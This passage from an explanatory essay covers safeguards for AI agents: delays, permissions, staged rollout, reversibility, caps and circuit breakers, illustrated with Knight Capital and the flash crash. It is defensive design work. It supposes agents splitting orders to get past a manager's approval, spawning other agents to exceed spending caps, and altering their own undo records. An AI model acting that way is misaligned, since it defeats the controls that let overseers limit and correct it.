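A compulsory delay suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse. A storage company might hide a deleted database immediately but keep the data for three days, which would have let PocketOS restore its database. The delay has to come between the final decision and its effect, unlike the one at Beanstalk, which ended before the vote.

The right length for a delay depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose they take ten minutes on average and are equally likely to notice in each minute until they do. With a ten-minute delay, they would notice about 63% of mistakes in time, and with a 30-minute delay, about 95%. But people need a reason to look. Knight's staff had nearly an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market, and nobody used that time. A notice of a pending deletion should go to a particular person who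 can cancel it, and such notices should be rare enough to stand out.

Restricted permissions limit the harm an agent can do at any speed, because the software checks them every time the agent acts. An agent that pays refunds doesn't need permission to delete a database, and the company can give it an account that holds only a day's refund money. Permissions that are harmless separately can still be dangerous together. An agent that needs to read customer records and send email for its work can also leak those records by email.

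In a staged release, a company first tries a new agent on a small share of its work. Suppose people need three days to notice a fault, and the agent starts with 1% of customers and doubles its share each day. It then handles 1%, 2% and 4% of a day's work before anyone stops it, and does about 2% of the harm that three days of full use would have done. If people instead notice only after 1,000 complaints, staging slows the complaints but doesn't reduce their number.

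The early stages also have to include the conditions that trigger the fault. Knight installed its new software in stages, starting on 27 July, but this didn't reveal the problem because the orders that activated the old code didn't arrive until 1 August.

### Undoing actions

Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people should often check a model's actions after they run, because a result can be easier to judge than a proposed command. This requires a way to reverse the action or, where that is impossible, to limit the damage it can do. Software can save a file before an agent changes it and restore the old version later. It can't undo an email that someone has read, so a company would have to restrict whom the agent can write to and what it can attach.

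The flash crash shows both the benefits and drawbacks of undoing actions. After the market closed that day, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator cancelled every trade priced 60% or more away from the pre-crash level, over 20,000 in all. This helped people who had sold shares for a penny, but not those who had sold at 59% below the earlier price. Trading firms had also worried about cancellations when deciding during the crash whether to keep trading. If a firm bought shares and resold them, and the exchanges cancelled only one of the two trades, the firm would be left with a position it hadn't chosen. In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling trades.

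Undoing an agent's work gets harder as other people and programs build on it. If the ten-agent company restores its customer accounts to their state an hour earlier, it loses the good changes from that hour's 7,200 actions as well as the bad ones. It would do better to record how to reverse each action separately. The agents must not be able to alter those records, because a faulty agent could then destroy the information needed to undo its mistakes.

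### Staying under the limit

An agent that pays one wrong $50 refund an hour will never reach a cap of 20 a minute, but it will cost the company $438,000 in a year. Random checks work better against such slow losses. The reviewer who samples one action in 60 would first catch a wrong refund after about 120 of them, or five days and $6,000. If the refunds look legitimate to the reviewer, a monthly limit on the total may be the only way to stop them.

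Splitting work across agents can also defeat a cap. If each of ten agents can pay 20 refunds a minute, a fault they all share can cost ten times what the company is willing to lose. An agent that can start other agents could also push losses past that amount without breaking its own cap. The SEC's rule for brokers deals with this by limiting the total of each customer's orders and the total of the broker's own orders. For agents, the equivalent is a cap on the bank account or database they share.

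An agent can also split the work itself. If it has learned that smaller purchase orders go through faster, it might place two 25,000-euro orders instead of the single 50,000-euro order that needs a manager's approval in Besanson's design. This would bypass the limit even if the agent never intended to avoid the manager.

Attackers won't cap their own agents. The owner of a system can limit what any outsider can do to it, for example by restricting login attempts, but an attacker may spread the attempts over thousands of accounts. Attackers can also trigger a circuit breaker deliberately. If a system stops all payments when refunds reach 20 a minute, somebody could send enough valid refund requests to shut the service down. A cap on defensive agents can give intruders more time, so a company may need different limits during an attack than on an ordinary day.

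A company that holds every payment for eight minutes may also lose customers to a competitor that pays immediately. Competition makes it hard for a single developer to slow down AI development for the same reason. Exchanges avoid this problem when a halt applies to all of them. But identical rules bring back the danger from the flash crash, because agents at many companies might stop at the same moment and leave others without a service they depend on.

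### Can people choose the trigger in advance?

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that an emergency switch that shuts an agent down after certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance. That will often be impossible when an agent works on its own in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

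The first objection is strongest against switches that look for a particular kind of misbehaviour. The Chicago exchange's rule didn't depend on anyone foreseeing the mutual fund's sale, and a working $2 million limit could have stopped Knight's system without anyone foreseeing that old code might start running. Limits on money spent, records deleted or messages sent can catch faults nobody has imagined, because they count effects, whatever their cause. They are much less useful when the harm is hard to count. For example, an agent that gives slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people may do serious damage without crossing any limit.

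Ensuring that an agent stops in a safe state is harder, because it may halt halfway through a job such as moving customer records. Designers can have it complete or cancel a group of related steps before it stops, as databases do. But they would have to decide in advance which steps belong together, and an agent chooses many of its steps only during the run.

*Regulating AI Agents* also finds a gap in Europe's AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system can build in oversight measures or leave them to the deployer. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight and suspend the system when certain risks arise, but the paper argues that these duties don't clearly require them to set up complex oversight measures. A provider could therefore specify a sensible spending limit that the deployer never connects to the agent's payments, much as Knight never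 connected its $2 million limit to its orders.
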